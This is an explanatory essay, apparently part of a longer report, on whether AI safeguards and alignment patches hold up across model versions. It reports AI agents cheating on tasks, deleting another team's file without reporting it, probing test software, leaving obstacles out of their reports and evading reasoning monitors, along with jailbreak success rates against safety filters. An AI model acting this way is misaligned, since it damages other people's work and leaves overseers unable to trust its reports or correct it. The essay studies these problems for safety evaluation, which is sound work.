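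Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in about ten years. Carlini, a computer security researcher, spent much of that time showing that published defences did not work. One defence, published at a leading security conference, appeared to work almost perfectly in the paper's own test. Carlini changed a single character in the test code and found that the classifier's accuracy under attack was 5%.

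In 2020, researchers introduced a stronger standard test, applied it to earlier defences, and found that the best results had been improving steadily. Carlini thought at the time that accuracy under attack might soon reach about 90%, but it levelled off over the next four years.

This history only partly resembles a pesticide treadmill. Lime-sulphur killed San Jose scale before it stopped working, but many of these defences probably never worked and only passed weak tests. Carlini also does not argue that one failed defence made the next failure more likely. The history is better evidence that developers can mistake a poor patch for a good one, even when they have a clear definition of success and an automatic way to check for it.

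Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition for a language model's answers, so researchers often use another language model to judge them. A developer who used the same judge as a filter would get a perfect score, because the filter would block every answer that the judge considered harmful. Harmful answers that the judge missed would get through and count as safe. Carlini co-wrote the paper, so its pessimism is not independent of his.

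Carlini said he could check a new image defence in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. He accepted that text might be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible inputs. He also conceded that image researchers may have made their problem too hard by assuming that an attacker could inspect the whole model and change any pixel.

### Are safeguards becoming harder to break?

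A company that runs a language model on its own computers can protect it by keeping its parameters secret, putting filters around it and banning suspicious users. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that filters developed by Anthropic cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the filters for a week. After five days, four people had got past all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests. An early version of the filters had refused many harmless requests and needed about 20% more computing, but later versions refused fewer and needed less computing.

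The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has measured how much effort attackers need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. But AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

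Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan is a security company that pays people to attack AI models in public contests. The tracker reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models in public testing. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, and about three-quarters of the people never succeeded.

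In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 6 attempts on Nemotron and 230 on Terra. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these numbers are only a rough comparison. An attacker who finds a working method can also reuse it until the developer blocks it.

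AISI's comparison shows the opposite trend to that of Long Island's potato beetles, which overcame most new insecticides faster than the ones before. But a new model can still be weaker than the last one. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the two models.

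### Cheating in successive models

Filters can stop outsiders from misusing a model without making the model itself more honest. Gray Swan therefore separately tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios that it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

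GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. This ranking is weak evidence about the effects of patching, because the developers differ in many other ways. Successive models from one developer are a better comparison.

Two other groups have tested successive OpenAI models. Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a program they could not beat fairly. Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) describes the experiment. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted attempts to break the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. ifeng's *最新安全评估报告* (2026) gives AISI's results.

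| Task | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Palisade Research) | o1-preview: 36% | o3: 88% |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| Ordinary agent tasks (Gray Swan) | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Ordinary agent tasks (Gray Swan) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0–19.5% |

Cheating rose sharply between the two models in the chess experiment but stayed about the same in AISI's tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 AISI runs (14%), and chance could easily explain the differences between the three models tested. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so Anthropic's improvement is probably real. The Gemini comparison is less exact because the Gemini 4 models may not be direct replacements for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

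The recent Claude and Gemini models did better than the earlier ones, which would be unexpected if correcting cheating generally led to more of it. But these figures don't show that patches caused the improvement, because developers also change a model's size, data and training methods between versions. The rise in cheating in the chess experiment may also have had nothing to do with patches.

A low rate could also mean that testers missed more of the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models AISI tested did not report their cheating when asked. AISI also found that reading the models' reasoning did not reveal every case. Before AISI published its results on the models' abilities, people reviewed what the models had done. This review is slower but does not rely on a model to report its own cheating.

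In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) avoided the problem of comparing different models by changing only the instructions. He and his colleagues at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One set did not mention cheating. Another told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

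Cheating fell from 33.0% with no instruction against cheating to 8.5% with the strictest one. It also became much less common after most of the patches in the training experiments. Four models cheated more after a warning, but some of these increases could be chance, because each model tried each task only once per set of instructions and a single extra case would raise its rate by more than four percentage points.

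The remaining cheating shifted from searching the internet to probing the software that ran the tests. The warnings may have led some models to switch methods, or they may have stopped mainly internet searches, leaving probing as a larger share of the cheating.

### Do tests still predict behaviour in use?

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model behaves much the same outside the test. Models often recognise that they are being tested, and some reason about how the test works. In one example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and what they would catch. Many researchers worry that such a model will behave well only when it recognises a test.

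Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use. They studied how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks.

The researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For instance, a model might mistake a test of whether it obeys warnings for a test of persistence, and carry on when it should stop.

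This means some safety tests have made models look worse than they are. The result is less reassuring about future models, because a model that reliably works out what a test is for could behave better in the test than in real use. The study also covers only decisions that arise often enough in real use to compare, so it probably reveals little about rare opportunities to do serious damage.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen's results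 show that a model that recognises a test can also score lower if it misunderstands the test's purpose.

Other developers' models may be getting harder to monitor too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Patches are one possible cause, as Google's accident shows, but models could also become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, even without patches.

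The decline has not been steady. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because there was no test for this ability yet. Some of what looks like a new problem may therefore have existed before testers could measure it.

Basing tests on real work can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour from a simulated deployment that used records of OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's coding tool. Such a simulation should resemble everyday use more closely than an invented scenario, though it can include only the kinds of work staff have already given the model.

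### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results still influence what companies release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

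The decision is evidence against the most pessimistic view of testing, that a capable model can hide every fault until after its release. It is weaker evidence that tests predict behaviour in use. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in public use. Hsu and Arnesen's findings leave open the possibility that it would have behaved better in use than in tests, but OpenAI would have taken a large risk by assuming so.

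OpenAI released a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about it on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The low rate suggests a successful correction, but Gray Swan's ranking cannot confirm this because it has no result for the shelved model.

Rejecting models that fail tests can also favour those with hidden faults. Suppose that each new version has a 50% chance of being sound, a 40% chance of a fault that the tests reveal and a 10% chance of one that they miss. If the developer keeps making new versions until one passes, the chance that the released model has a hidden fault rises from 10% to 10 in 60, or about 17%. Testing still helps, because a first version released untested would have a 50% chance of a fault, but a pass does not prove that a model is sound.

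### Changing tests and selective disclosure

Outsiders rarely see the model versions that companies reject. A public record of released models therefore leaves out many failures, as does a history of countries that escaped heavy pesticide use. GPT-6.1 Astra is known mainly because journalists reported on it.

Rando and colleagues note that companies often update released models without saying so, and that developers often patch a model against a particular jailbreak soon after someone reports it. These patches protect users, but a researcher who repeats an old attack can't tell whether the model has become safer in general or resists only that attack.

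Tests of the same model can also give different impressions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. A month later, AISI found that the model's results were close to those of its two predecessors. METR warns that the instructions and software around a model can affect how often it cheats. A tester who changes either one between versions may mistake the effect for a difference between the models.

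The amount of cheating that testers report also depends on how closely they look. Kouremetis cited one earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of records and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. When his team examined 1,518 runs individually, it found that 37.1% of successes without a warning involved cheating. The models and methods differed, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about any apparent rise in cheating, as with the counts of resistant weeds in different countries.

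Companies also influence which results become public. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its full reasoning before release, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account, but they can't know what another company's review may have removed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

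Most public comparisons are between successive released models, which may differ by many patches and a new round of training. To isolate the effect of one patch, an outside tester would also need the unpatched copy, which developers usually have.
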